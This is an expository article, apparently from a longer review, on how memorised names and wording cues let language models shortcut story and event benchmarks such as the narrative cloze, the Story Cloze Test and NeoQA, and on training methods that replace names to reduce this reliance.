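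Wu and colleagues also compared transcripts from the year before GPT-4o-mini's cutoff with transcripts from the same companies after it. If the model had memorized which companies were downgraded, its scores should have been more accurate for the earlier year. They weren't, for either twelve-month or three-month forecasts, and Wu and colleagues found little evidence of look-ahead bias. But if GPT-4o-mini learned as little about the months before its cutoff as GPT-4 Turbo did, much of that year was nearly new to it too. Their result is therefore compatible with the premium that *DatedGPT* measured.

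New texts also stop being useful once the next model trains on them, and they remove only $L$. An article published tomorrow about Pfizer still names a company the model knows a lot about, so Pfizer's reputation can still influence the answer.

### Invented news

NeoQA uses fictional companies and people. Glockner and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 15 timelines of ten events each, with 393 named entities and 1,800 news articles. They compared the names with Wikipedia to avoid well-known real ones. GPT-4o could still have retold a real scandal under invented names, so for each new event it proposed several mutually exclusive continuations, and a program picked one at random.

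In one timeline, the blogger Selvia Renek publishes an investigation that spreads under the hashtag #SourcingScandal. In a later article, she questions whether a certification programme will be robust enough. One test question is what concern the investigation's author raised about the programme. To answer it, a model has to match Renek's name across the two articles.

Glockner and colleagues then removed the articles that supplied one of the facts. The right response is to choose "unanswerable" from the seven options. Other questions contain a false assumption or ask for a detail that the articles don't give, and these are always unanswerable. This is the percentage of right responses to each type:

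| Question | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked facts, all present | 67.5 | 79.4 | 88 |
| Linked facts, something missing | 26.7 | 41.7 | 25.3 |
| Time between events, all present | 42.9 | 67.3 | 84 |
| Time between events, something missing | 23.1 | 62.1 | 58 |
| False assumption | 16.2 | 38.6 | 15 |
| Detail not in the articles | 21.8 | 26.7 | 15 |

GPT-4 Turbo answered only a sample of 499 questions. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

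The most revealing errors on the linked questions occurred when the link was missing. Suppose the articles no longer say that Renek wrote the investigation, but still report her doubts about the programme. The seven Qwen and Phi models that Glockner and colleagues tested in full often still gave the original answer, which accounted for 70% to 91% of their errors in such cases. Renek doesn't exist, so the models can't have remembered what she did. They probably took a shortcut, matching the words about the programme and ignoring the missing connection.

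The invented news has weaknesses too. Glockner and colleagues discarded 42.5% of the answerable questions because GPT-4o couldn't answer them from the facts that were supposed to be sufficient. This removed faulty questions, but probably also some that were just difficult. When people checked 350 of the remaining examples, the majority answer matched the expected one 94% of the time.

A more serious problem appeared when GPT-4 Turbo answered 250 four-option questions without seeing the articles. It scored 24.4% on questions about the time between events, no better than guessing. But it scored 53.6% on questions that linked two facts, although it could not have known anything about the people involved. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious clues in the questions and suspect that text written by one language model is easier for a similar model to predict. A test on invented news therefore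 needs a run without the articles as a baseline, because the score expected from random guessing can be far too low.

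## Shortcuts inside the story and event tests themselves

Models can also partly solve older tests of event knowledge without using the text they are supposed to understand. Memorised names are of little use in these tests, because some replace each name with a letter and others use everyday characters nobody has heard of. But researchers later found another shortcut in each kind of test.

### Guessing the missing event

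Chambers and Jurafsky tested their 2008 program with the narrative cloze. The researcher takes a chain of events that share a participant and removes one event. The program then ranks all the events it knows by how well they fill the gap. Chambers (2017), in *Behind the Scenes of an Evolving Event Cloze Test*, gives the example "The police arrested Jon but he escaped. Jon fled the country." This becomes the chain

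(arrested, object), (escaped, subject), (fled, subject)

If the last event is missing, a good program ranks "fled, subject" near the top.

Rudinger, Rastogi and colleagues (2015), in *Script Induction as Language Modeling*, trained several programs on 16.7 million chains from The New York Times and gave them 17,836 of these tests, with 12,452 events to choose from:

| Program | Average rank of the right event | Right event in the top 50 |
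|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each event, ignoring the chain | 400 | 48.0% |
| PMI, the 2008 method | 1,115 | 28.6% |
| Probabilities of ordered event pairs | 868 | 48.3% |
| Language model over events | 292 | 56.8% |

The first program makes the same guesses for every chain, yet it did much better than PMI. Rudinger and colleagues concluded that either language models are better at learning scripts or the narrative cloze is a poor test of script knowledge, but they did not settle which.

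Chambers answered that the test had changed since 2008. In the original, people extracted the chains by hand, used only the central chain of each document and counted each event once. From 2012, researchers generated the tests automatically from all chains and kept repeated events, and variants of "said" made up 20% of the data. One chain of ten events contains "said" five times, so a program that always guesses "said" gets 50% on it. If each of the six distinct events counted once, the program would get 1/6 ≈ 17%.

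PMI divides by how common each event is, so it favours rare events. In Chambers's experiment on Associated Press news, it ranked the right event in its top 50 in only 3.8% of tests, compared with 33.8% for frequency alone. When Chambers stopped PMI from guessing rare events, its score rose to 39.1%. So PMI had learned a good deal about which events go together, but its first score didn't reflect this. For a chain in which someone scored, set up and headed, the frequency program's first guesses were "said", "have" and "had", while PMI's were "scored", "beat" and "played".

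This shortcut depends on the corpus, as names do. Journalists constantly report what people said, but the workers who wrote ROCStories had instructions not to use quotations. According to Mostafazadeh and colleagues, the two most common events in those stories, "go" and "get", each make up less than 2% of the total. A program that learned from news to guess "said" would gain little by guessing it in ROCStories.

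### Two repairs

A multiple-choice version of the narrative cloze gives the program five candidates instead of thousands: the right event and four random ones. *A Generative Approach for Script Event Prediction via Contrastive Fine-tuning* (2022) describes how researchers build the questions from New York Times articles. The wrong events keep the protagonist and take their other participants from the same article, so names hardly help. But a random verb with a random object may make no sense, and a program might reject it without using the chain. On one version of the test, *Rich Event Modeling for Script Event Prediction* (2022) reports 31.4% accuracy for PMI and 60.1% for the best model, against 20% for guessing.

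Weber, Balasubramanian and Chambers (2017), in *Event Representations with Tensor-based Compositions*, cleaned such a test by hand. They removed very frequent events and obvious extraction errors. They kept a question only if the right answer seemed plausible to a person and shared a participant with the rest of the chain. They also put participants from the chain into the five wrong answers, so that a matching participant would not reveal the right one.

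Their best model scored 46.5% on the automatic version and 72.1% on the cleaned one, where guessing would get about 17%. Removing a shortcut should lower scores, so the increase is probably because cleaning also removed unanswerable questions. The two scores therefore don't show how much frequent events had helped. The cleaned test does separate the models better, with the best model's lead over an ordinary neural network growing from 1.2 to 3.6 points. Averaged word vectors scored only 26.7%, so a general sense of topic is not enough to do well.

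But even bare events contain lexical cues. In another of their tests, a model should rate "police catch robber" as more similar to "authorities apprehend suspect" than to "police catch disease". Averaged word vectors were right in 5.2% of cases and the best model in 43.5%, both below the 50% expected by chance. Shared words misled these models more often than not, even though they had trained on New York Times events.

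The second repair keeps the automatic test but leaves out questions whose answer is a common event. Weber, Rudinger and Van Durme (2020), in *Causal Inference of Script Knowledge*, used chains from 7,101 novels and gave each program 100 guesses. Besides PMI and a language model, they tested a causal method, which estimates how much inserting one event into a text would raise the probability of another. It is meant to ignore pairs such as eating popcorn and crying, which may occur together only because people do both at sad films. These are the percentages of questions for which the right event was among the guesses:

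| Common events excluded as answers | Language model | PMI | Causal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Top 50 | 28.1 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Top 100 | 9.7 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Top 200 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Top 500 | 0.25 | 7.0 | 9.1 |

The language model's lead came almost entirely from common events. The questions left after removing the 200 most common events include some with informative answers, such as "drink" and "pay", which the model hardly ever found.

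The language model may still have learned something about the rare events. The test excluded common events from the answers, but nothing in the description suggests that the programs had to stop guessing them. A language model that filled its 100 guesses with common events would score almost zero even if it ranked the rare ones sensibly. This resembles the lost threshold in the earlier worked example.

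Human ratings are inconclusive. When Weber and colleagues had people rate how likely each program's suggestion was to follow three given events, the language model's suggestions averaged 57.4 out of 100 and the causal method's 60.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the language model tended to suggest "X made" and "X came", which people may have rated well because they can follow almost any event.

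### Choosing the right ending

Mostafazadeh and colleagues designed the Story Cloze Test to replace the narrative cloze. In the test, a model reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. In one story, Karen's new roommate at college invites her to a concert, and the show is exhilarating. The right ending is "Karen became good friends with her roommate", and the wrong one is "Karen hated her roommate".

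Crowd workers wrote both endings for each story. Each ending had to include a character from the story, which limits the use of names, and had to be realistic when read alone. Other workers then rated the completed stories, and the researchers kept only the cases in which all three raters agreed, 3,742 out of 13,500. Humans score 100% because of this selection.

They tried several programs, including narrative chains learned from news and from stories:

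| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choose the first ending | 51.3% |
| Choose the ending with more words and phrases from the story | 49.4% |
| Narrative chains learned from Associated Press news | 47.8% |
| Narrative chains learned from ROCStories | 49.4% |
| Averaged word vectors | 53.9% |
| Neural network trained on ROCStories | 58.5% |

With 1,871 test cases, the margin of error is about 2.3 points, so neither set of chains did clearly better or worse than guessing. The choice of corpus hardly mattered in this early test of transfer from news to stories because the method was too crude. It reduced events to verbs and roles, so it could not distinguish going to a homeless shelter from going to the beach.

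These low scores suggested that the test had no easy shortcuts. A year later, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, reached 72.4% without using the story. Their simple classifier used only the length of each ending and its short sequences of words and characters. The best system at the time scored only 2.3 points higher.

The instructions can explain this, but differences between authors can't, because the same worker wrote both endings for a story. When workers had to write a wrong ending, they wrote slightly shorter sentences, used fewer pronouns and chose more negative words, such as "hates". The classifier learned these habits from about 3,400 labelled endings in the validation set. The earlier programs had trained on complete ROCStories or other texts, which contain no deliberately wrong endings.

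Schwartz and colleagues also trained a language model on ROCStories. When it chose the ending with the higher probability given the story, it scored 55%. It did much better, 67.7%, when they divided out how probable the ending was in general:

$$\frac{p(\text{ending} \mid \text{story})}{p(\text{ending})}$$

The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of story and ending. So the language model had learned more about stories than its raw probabilities suggested. Adding its scores to the style classifier raised accuracy to 75.2%.

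### Rewriting the endings

In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) found that wrong endings contained more negation than right ones. Wrong endings also mentioned pizza more often, perhaps because workers who quickly needed a wrong object thought of a common one. Right endings tended to use pronouns where wrong endings used names. A name in the ending was therefore evidence against it, whoever the character was, even though the test was meant to avoid the names in the news.

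They built a new version from newly written stories. Workers changed the last sentence of a complete story so that the story no longer made sense. The new sentence had to be about as long as the old one, and workers couldn't simply insert "not".

| Method | Original test | Rebuilt test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the endings | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Best earlier system, which also uses the story | 77.6% | 60.8% |
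| Averaged word vectors | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| People | 100% | 100% |

The best system lost 16.8 points and fell below the classifier that ignores the story. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the system had relied on the endings' wording, and they acknowledge that 64.4% is still high for a classifier that uses only the endings. Word vectors improved by 5.5 points, perhaps because workers often replaced a word that fitted the story's topic with one that didn't. If so, the rebuilding weakened a style cue and strengthened a topic cue.

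### Hiding part of the input

The classifier that sees only the endings is a partial-input baseline. The researcher hides a part of the input that the task is supposed to require and measures how much of the score survives:

$$\text{share surviving} = \frac{\text{score with part hidden} - \text{chance}}{\text{full score} - \text{chance}}$$

On the original Story Cloze Test, this share is (71.5 − 50)/(77.6 − 50) ≈ 78%. On the rebuilt test it is 133%, because the best system tested did worse than the baseline. The same check works for the narrative cloze, with a program that ranks events by frequency and ignores the chain as the baseline. Fifty random guesses would include the right event 0.4% of the time. In Rudinger and colleagues' experiment, the frequency ranking achieved about 84% of the language model's advantage over that chance rate.

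These calculations compare different programs, so they describe the tests better than they describe any one model. A high share means a model could have got most of its score from the visible part, but it doesn't show that the model did so when given the whole input.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, add that success with partial input isn't always a flaw. They gave twelve language models only the answer choices of science and general knowledge questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four choices. The models' written reasoning included some shallow tricks, such as picking the odd one out, and attempts to work out the missing question. When models tried to work out the question on ARC, their guess matched the real one in 83% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones. Written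 reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, although these traces passed the researchers' checks.

In another Story Cloze case, the two endings are "Tom asked Sheryl to marry him" and "He wiped mud off of his boot". A reader can guess the right one without the story, because a proposal is a more natural ending. Guessing this way takes knowledge of stories, but it doesn't show that the reader can tell whether a proposal fits the four sentences before it.

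A test can contain shortcuts even when its baseline is low. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Other researchers had made a cleaned version, GoldenSwag, on which models shown only the choices did worse. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the choices alone, it scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag. GoldenSwag still contained cues that models without this training had missed.

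A more basic limitation of hiding the story is that it can't reveal whether programs pick an ending because it repeats a name from the story. Without the story, the baseline can't use that cue and falls to chance, so the researcher may wrongly conclude that the test has no shortcut. Detecting the cue requires a baseline that is given both the story and the endings but can only match words. Mostafazadeh and colleagues ran one, and it scored 49.4%, about chance, so repeated words were no help in their test.

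### Partial inputs for the transfer from news to stories

The wording bias does not affect the 2019 experiment, in which a news-trained model scored 0.85 on mixtures of two stories. Every sentence in those mixtures comes from ordinary ROCStories, and none was written to be wrong. But a model can still pick out the distractors by topic. *GSLM2* (2026), which tests speech models, uses a version of the Story Cloze Test with the same trade-off. The wrong ending is the right ending of another story, and the paper describes this version as mainly a test of topical and overall coherence.

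The obvious part to hide in the mixtures is the query. When one story is mixed with unconnected sentences, a program without it could still look for the sentences that resemble each other, and a high score would show that it doesn't need the query. With two complete stories, a program could sort the sentences perfectly, but its only clue to which story to choose would be that the target has four sentences left and the other has five.

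To separate the effect of names from that of events, a researcher would have to blank out every word in each sentence except the names and pronouns. If the program scored 0.70, names and pronouns would be enough to produce most of its advantage over the chance level of 0.44. The remaining 0.15 would have to come from other words, which could indicate either topics or events.

For tests with two endings, both the news-trained and the story-trained model need a run without the story. Schwartz and colleagues found that their classifier could tell original ROCStories endings from newly written wrong ones 75.6% of the time, but from newly written right ones only 68.5% of the time. Right endings are thus more like the originals in style. A model trained on ROCStories may prefer them for that reason, an advantage that a news-trained model lacks. With invented numbers, the results might look like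 this:

| Training data | Story shown | Story hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Stories | 80% | 72% | 8 points |

The news-trained model scores 10 points lower than the other model when the story is shown, but this gap does not show a failure to transfer. Showing the story raises the news-trained model's score slightly more than the other model's. It scores lower because it is worse at using the style of the endings to choose between them.

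The XLNet model in the earlier section, which chose the right ending 71.8% of the time after training on news, needs the same check. The fair baseline is XLNet's own score with the first four sentences hidden. The 72.4% from Schwartz and colleagues' classifier is not a fair baseline because that classifier was trained on labelled endings and XLNet was not.

### How current models do

The scores above for the narrative cloze and the Story Cloze Test are out of date. Language models have since come close to a perfect score on the Story Cloze Test. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) lists scores of 96.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 99.6% for GPT-4 on the English part of XStoryCloze, a multilingual version of the test, and both are now old models. The known wording cues gave about 72%, so GPT-4 probably used the stories, unless it had memorised the test.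 Either way, models now make too few errors on this test for it to measure how much a model loses by learning from news instead of stories.

An open-ended narrative cloze is still difficult. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Confabulation*, used an archive of Black writing and thought, much of it unpublished, to make timelines for 156 little-known people. They hid one event in each timeline and asked models to write it. To limit memorisation, they searched the public training data of the OLMo-2 models and excluded people whose names occurred there 100 times or more, as well as documents with many matching sentences. GPT-5-chat did best, with 59.7%, and was the only model to exceed 50% on most prompts. Its training data are not public, so it may have seen some of the material.

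The models had no answers to choose from, so they couldn't exploit the wording of wrong options. But an answer counts as correct if its text embedding is similar enough to that of the real event, and Manchanda and Shivaswamy showed that a shared name can affect this kind of similarity more than the events do. A model that repeats the right person's name might therefore get credit for the wrong event. Sui and colleagues also found that most models did best on plain biographical events, which are probably easier to guess from knowing how lives usually go.

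*From Single- to Cross-Document* (2026) uses a multiple-choice test in which a model reads a series of news articles and picks the event reported in the next one from four or five options. The researchers paraphrase the right option and remove specific details so that the model can't just match words. They also add irrelevant articles from the same group to discourage shallow matching. If the wrong options keep more of their details, though, the model could identify the right one by its vagueness. Running the test with the articles hidden would show whether this happens.

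## Training models to depend less on names

Cleaning up a test gives researchers a better idea of what a model has learned, but to make the model depend less on names, they have to change its training so that names no longer help with the answer. They can change the examples for one task, the pairs of texts that a model learns to compare, or all the text it is trained on from the start.

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, made questions about CNN and Daily Mail articles by taking a bullet point that summarised an article and hiding one name, as in "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson". A program then replaced every entity in the question and the article with a marker such as "ent212". It shuffled the markers each time the model saw the example, because the model might otherwise have learned to link "ent212" with Clarkson.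 The model therefore had to find the producer by reading the article.

Replacing the names removed memorised links between them but left an easier cue, which was how often each entity appeared. The most frequent entity in a CNN article was the right answer 30.5% of the time, although articles mentioned about 25 entities on average. In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) attribute this to news stories usually having few important entities and a single event. According to *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension* (2016), later research found that replacing the names was less effective than expected.

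Martin, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2017), in *Event Representations for Automated Story Generation with Deep Neural Nets*, generalised the events too. Their program reduced each sentence of a film plot to a verb and up to three other words. It then replaced people's names with numbered tags, other nouns with broader categories ("car" became "self-propelled vehicle") and verbs with classes. This greatly lowered perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. But by the formula in the paper, perplexity depends only on how often each word occurs, so merging words lowers it even if the model has learned nothing about stories. The model's predictions matched the real next event more closely when the events kept their original words.

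### Retellings with different names

Models are most likely to rely on names when they have to recognise that two texts tell the same story, because retellings usually keep the characters' names. Hatzel and Biemann (2024), in *Story Embeddings*, trained a model called StoryEmb on about 30,000 stories, each with up to five plot summaries. The summaries came from Wikipedia in different languages and were machine-translated into English. In one version of the data, a program replaced the characters' names in each summary, so that two summaries of the same story no longer shared character names.

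StoryEmb turns each summary into a vector. Training pulls the vectors of two summaries of the same story together and pushes those of different stories apart, which is called contrastive training. A common loss for this is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{y},\,\mathbf{y}^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(\mathbf{y},\,\mathbf{y}^+)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{\cos(\mathbf{y},\,\mathbf{y}_i^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the vector of a story, $\mathbf{y}^+$ that of its retelling and $\mathbf{y}_i^-$ that of an unrelated story. A small $\tau$ magnifies differences in similarity. Hatzel and Biemann use a different loss for the same purpose.

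An invented example shows how shared names can keep a model from learning about events. Suppose a story has one retelling and 999 unrelated stories to compare it with, and $\tau$ is 0.05. The unrelated stories each have a similarity of 0.3 to the story, while shared names raise the retelling's similarity to 0.8. The fraction in the formula is then about 0.96 and the loss 0.04, so learning about events would barely lower the loss. If the retelling has new names, its similarity drops to 0.3, the fraction is 1/1,000 and the loss is 6.9. The model can then lower the loss only by using something other than names.

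Hatzel and Biemann tested how often the closest text to a summary really told the same story. They used nearly 10,000 Wikipedia summaries and a separate set of 266 summaries of films and their remakes, each with the original names and with replaced ones. These are the percentages of correct matches:

| Model | Same film, original names | Same film, names replaced | Remakes, original names | Remakes, names replaced |
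|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5, the model they started from | 73.7 | 33.2 | 49.4 | 22.8 |
| StoryEmb, trained with original names | 83.8 | 47.6 | 63.1 | 40.6 |
| StoryEmb, trained with replaced names | 94.6 | 82.6 | 83.3 | 75.1 |
| Sentence-T5, a general embedding model | 95.0 | 67.3 | 76.6 | 51.9 |

On summaries of the same film, replacing the names lowered the score of the ordinary version of StoryEmb by 36 points and that of a version trained with replaced names by 12. The version trained with replaced names also did better on texts that kept their names, which surprised Hatzel and Biemann.

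Part of that advantage comes from when they stopped the training. They trained both versions until scores on texts with replaced names stopped improving, which took only three steps of 1,000 pairs each. With more training, the version trained with original names kept improving on texts with original names, presumably by relying on names more and more. On remakes, however, two extra steps raised its score only from 63.1% to 63.3%, so early stopping doesn't explain the 20-point gap there.

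Replacing names in the training data made almost no difference on a task where names don't help. StoryEmb chose the right ending for ROCStories stories 89.4% of the time after training with original names and 89.2% with replaced ones, compared with 78.5% for E5. Training on retellings therefore seems to have helped StoryEmb choose endings whether or not the names were replaced.

The training also strengthened another shortcut, which was matching texts by their dates. The program that replaced the names did not replace dates, and two summaries of the same film often contain the same ones. Hatzel and Biemann estimated how much each kind of word contributed to the similarity between 50 sentences and other sentences. Compared with E5, StoryEmb relied less on the names of people and organisations, slightly more on verbs, and about one and a half times as much on dates.

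A model can also match texts that share no names because they have the same subject, even if their events differ. In one of Hatzel and Biemann's examples, StoryEmb ranked a scene from one detective story as the 17th closest to a scene from another, while E5 ranked it 221st. The scenes share no names, but both are about a stolen necklace, so StoryEmb may have matched the course of events or just the subject.

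### Wrong answers that look right

The unrelated stories in contrastive training usually differ from the target in subject as well as names, so a model can still learn to match topics. *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience* (Sterner, Lascarides and Keller, 2026) addresses this by adding distractors that closely resemble the target. In one ROCStories story, Ricky and Bob are playing tennis when Bob's serve hits Ricky on the head, and Ricky faints. The story's "narrative twin" tells the same events in other words, while the distractor keeps the characters and setting but changes the main event. The twin and the distractor both contain Ricky, Bob and tennis, so the model can't use these details to tell them apart.

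Sterner and colleagues had a language model write twins and distractors for 20,000 stories and used them to train BERT. They then tested whether the trained model could find the most important sentence in a story, which is the serve in this example. The model compares each sentence's vector with that of the whole story, and the most similar sentence counts as the most important. The researchers measured AUC against the choices of human readers:

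| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| None beyond BERT's own | 0.61 |
| Twins, with unrelated stories as wrong answers | 0.60 |
| The same, with names replaced in the twins | 0.66 |
| Twins and similar distractors, names kept | 0.76 |

Replacing the names raised the score by 0.06, while adding the distractors raised it by 0.16. Sterner and colleagues suspect that topic words remain a shortcut when only the names change. But some of the 0.16 may come from how the distractors were written. The language model that wrote them was instructed to change the main event, so the training examples already indicated which event mattered most, which is what the test measures.

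On longer film plots from Wikipedia, the distractors were other parts of the same plot, with the same characters but different events. Models trained on twins alone scored 0.63, those trained on twins with replaced names 0.65, and those trained on twins with distractors 0.66. These gaps are small, and the models without distractors also had to be trained in smaller batches.

Replacing names would be harder in Wang and colleagues' news mixtures. Two summaries of the same film can use different names, but names must stay consistent within an article for readers to follow who did what, so matching names would work as well as before.

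A program could instead rename the people in the distractor article after those in the target article. Both articles would then be about someone called Khashoggi, as if they shared a topic and people, but the model could still follow a person from one sentence to the next. Some mixtures would become impossible to sort, as with the articles about Gore and Bush. Nobody seems to have tried this on news. Wang and colleagues tried joint training on news and stories, which helped only slightly on rival accounts.

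### A contest on stories with similar plots

*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to recognise similar plots, which 46 teams entered. A system reads a short plot summary and decides which of two others is more like it. In the example from the guidelines, Anna loses her purse, and Dan finds and returns it. In one candidate, Brian loses his backpack but finds it himself. In the other, Alex loses an engagement ring while swimming, and Karen finds and returns it. The second is the right answer, though it shares no names or objects with Anna's story.

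Two random plots are rarely alike, so the organisers needed a way to find similar ones. They used StoryEmb, but subtracted part of the similarity that E5 measured, because E5 gives more weight to names and wording:

$$\text{score}(a,b) = \mathrm{sim}_{\text{StoryEmb}}(a,b) - \beta\,\mathrm{sim}_{\text{E5}}(a,b)^{\alpha}$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.5 and $\alpha$ to 1.5 or 2. Suppose StoryEmb gives two candidates similarities of 0.80 and 0.75, and E5 gives them 0.90 and 0.60. With $\alpha = 2$, their scores are 0.80 − 0.405 = 0.395 and 0.75 − 0.18 = 0.57, so the second candidate now ranks higher. For each story, the organisers took the candidate with the highest score and another from about the top 1% or 2%. People then judged which of the two was more similar to the story.

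Before that, two commercial language models had judged every case, and the organisers had removed those on which the models agreed. One model was wrong on each remaining case, so their average accuracy was exactly 50%. In a pilot without this filter, language models did very well and people did only slightly better. The contest therefore shows how systems do on unusually difficult cases, not on typical stories.

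In one part of the contest, systems chose between the candidates directly. In the other, they had to give each story a vector without knowing which stories it would be compared with. Each part had its own 400 test cases:

| System | Direct choice | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| Word overlap | 56.25% | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.00% | |
| StoryEmb | | 63.25% |
| E5 | | 66.75% |
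| Best entry | 78.00% | 72.00% |

Word overlap did only a little better than guessing, so the selection had removed most of that cue. The best entry for direct choice combined several answers from a language model by voting and, in difficult cases, compared the stories' themes, events and outcomes separately. It scored 78%, the same as the organisers' estimate for a single human annotator. They estimate that at most 89% of the expected answers are correct, so a perfect system might not score much above 89%.

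StoryEmb scored lower than E5, the model it was built from, although its training was meant to make it better at this. The comparison isn't fair, because both candidates were selected for being among the closest to the story by a score based on StoryEmb, which left StoryEmb little to distinguish them by. Choosing the highest scores also favours stories whose similarity StoryEmb overestimates. E5's lead of 14 out of 400 cases doesn't show that training with replaced names harmed the model.

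### Plot or genre?

The organisers also checked whether the vectors captured genre. For each system, they predicted a story's genre from the five stories with the closest vectors. Systems that predicted genre better also judged plots better, with a correlation of 0.67. Hatzel and colleagues conclude that narrative and genre are closely associated, which makes sense because a heist film and a romance tend to have different events.

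But a system could also get many cases right by preferring the candidate from the same genre, which it might recognise from words such as "detective" or "wedding". This would be a topic shortcut like those in news. A third possibility is that better embedding models are simply better at both tasks. To separate these explanations, the organisers could score only the cases where both candidates share the first story's genre.

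Such a shortcut may have helped systems match the human judgments too. Annotators ticked abstract theme as contributing significantly to the decision in 98.6% of cases, the course of action in 69.5% and the outcome in 42.4%. A system that recognised themes but not events could therefore agree with people fairly often.

### One team's test of placeholders

Tran and Dinh (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 4*, trained four embedding models with and without placeholders such as "Character_A" in place of names. These are their scores on the 400 test cases for direct choice:

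| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Change in correct cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 66.50% | 69.25% | +11 |
| Multilingual MPNet | 66.25% | 63.00% | −13 |
| LaBSE | 60.50% | 59.75% | −3 |
| MiniLM | 61.25% | 58.00% | −13 |

Only MPNet improved on the test set, although Tran and Dinh describe the improvements as consistent. Three of the four models improved on the development set, but the team had also trained on those 200 cases. They trained each model only once, so changes of 11 or 13 cases may be mostly luck.

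Removing names could also do little to improve results on this test, because the organisers had already avoided candidates with similar wording. If two stories did share a name, Tran and Dinh's program would replace it with the same placeholder in both, because it used one list of replacements for all three texts. This could remove what a model associates with the name, but the two stories would still share the placeholder.

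### Pretraining without names

StoryEmb and the other models trained to compare stories had already learned about real names before researchers tried to make them rely on names less. *Knowledgeless Language Models* describes models pretrained without most real names. The researchers replaced names throughout the pretraining text with placeholders such as "PERSON184", but kept numbers and dates. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on the same text with the names intact. They then trained both models on each task, and used placeholders in the test questions for the model pretrained without names.

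These are the results for a pair of models with 1.7 billion weights, after pretraining on 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of news and Wikipedia:

| Test | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, checking claims against evidence (F1) | 86.9 | 94.7 |
| HaluBench, detecting unsupported answers | 64.3 | 74.7 |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 55.9 | 59.8 |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 34.6 | 39.6 |
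| SQuAD without the passage | 33.4 | 1.8 |
| LAMA, facts from memory | 34.7 | 3.9 |

The model without names was better at using evidence and had almost no facts to recall. One test claim was that Taylor Swift wrote a song about artificial intelligence, and there was no evidence for or against it. The ordinary model answered "false". The model without names, which saw "PERSON467" in place of Taylor Swift, correctly answered that there wasn't enough information. When the researchers increased the pretraining text to 20 billion tokens, the model without names still scored higher on FEVER, with 95.1 against the ordinary model's 86.0.

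Replacing more names strengthened both effects. When the researchers replaced half of the names the software found, the average score for recall fell from 34.1% to 20.9%, and when they replaced all of them, it fell to 2.9%. The average for questions with evidence rose from 43.1% to 44.5% and then to 48.1%. The software found only about 87% of names, but the model recalled so little after full replacement that it can't have learned much from the names the software missed.

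### Is it really the names?

Damaging a training text in any way can sometimes make a model more robust. The researchers therefore also trained models on text with random words masked, with whole spans of words removed, or with names swapped for random names of the same type:

| Change to the pretraining text | Natural Questions | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 77.1 |
| Random words masked | 36.9 | 78.0 |
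| Spans of words removed | 37.5 | 78.6 |
| Names swapped at random | 38.1 | 79.2 |
| Names replaced with placeholders | 44.9 | 81.4 |

Natural Questions consists of questions people typed into a search engine, and here the models got passages that a search program found. The FEVER scores also seem to come from a version with retrieved evidence, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

The researchers call the improvements from the other changes minor. That is fair for Natural Questions, where swapping names achieved about a quarter of the gain from placeholders, but on FEVER it achieved about half. Swapping also seems to have broken the link between mentions of the same person, so a text might start with one name and continue with another. Placeholders keep that link if the text repeats a name in the same form. A fairer control would replace every mention of a name in a document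 with the same random name.

Part of the benefit also comes from hiding the names in the test questions. The FEVER score of one model pretrained without names fell from 93.8 to 89.6 when the questions contained real names instead of placeholders. Testing an ordinary model on questions with placeholders would show how much it could gain without any change to its pretraining.

The gain on CommonsenseQA is harder to explain, because a typical question, such as how you show that you agree with someone, has no names to distract a model. The researchers suggest that text without names contains less redundant detail, so a model learns more from the same amount of it. Their model trained without names needed only 1.4 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 2.5 billion. If so, some of the improvement on the other tests may also come from better general learning rather than from relying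 less on names. It is unknown whether the benefit would last in models trained on trillions of tokens.

### What removing names costs

Names carry information, and a model that hasn't learned this information can't use it to fill in what a text leaves out. It can't guess that a Commander Kamal is probably Afghan, or know that an annual income of $10 million would be a disaster for Apple. If a search program finds no useful passage, the model can do little except decline to answer.

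A model may be able to get better at using evidence and still keep most of the facts it knows. The researchers continued pretraining an ordinary model on text with placeholders. Its average score on questions with evidence rose from 43.1% to 46.8%, about three quarters of the gain from removing names from the start, while its recall of facts fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. The extra training itself may have caused some of the improvement. Some of the paper's averages don't match its individual scores, so small differences between averages may not mean much.

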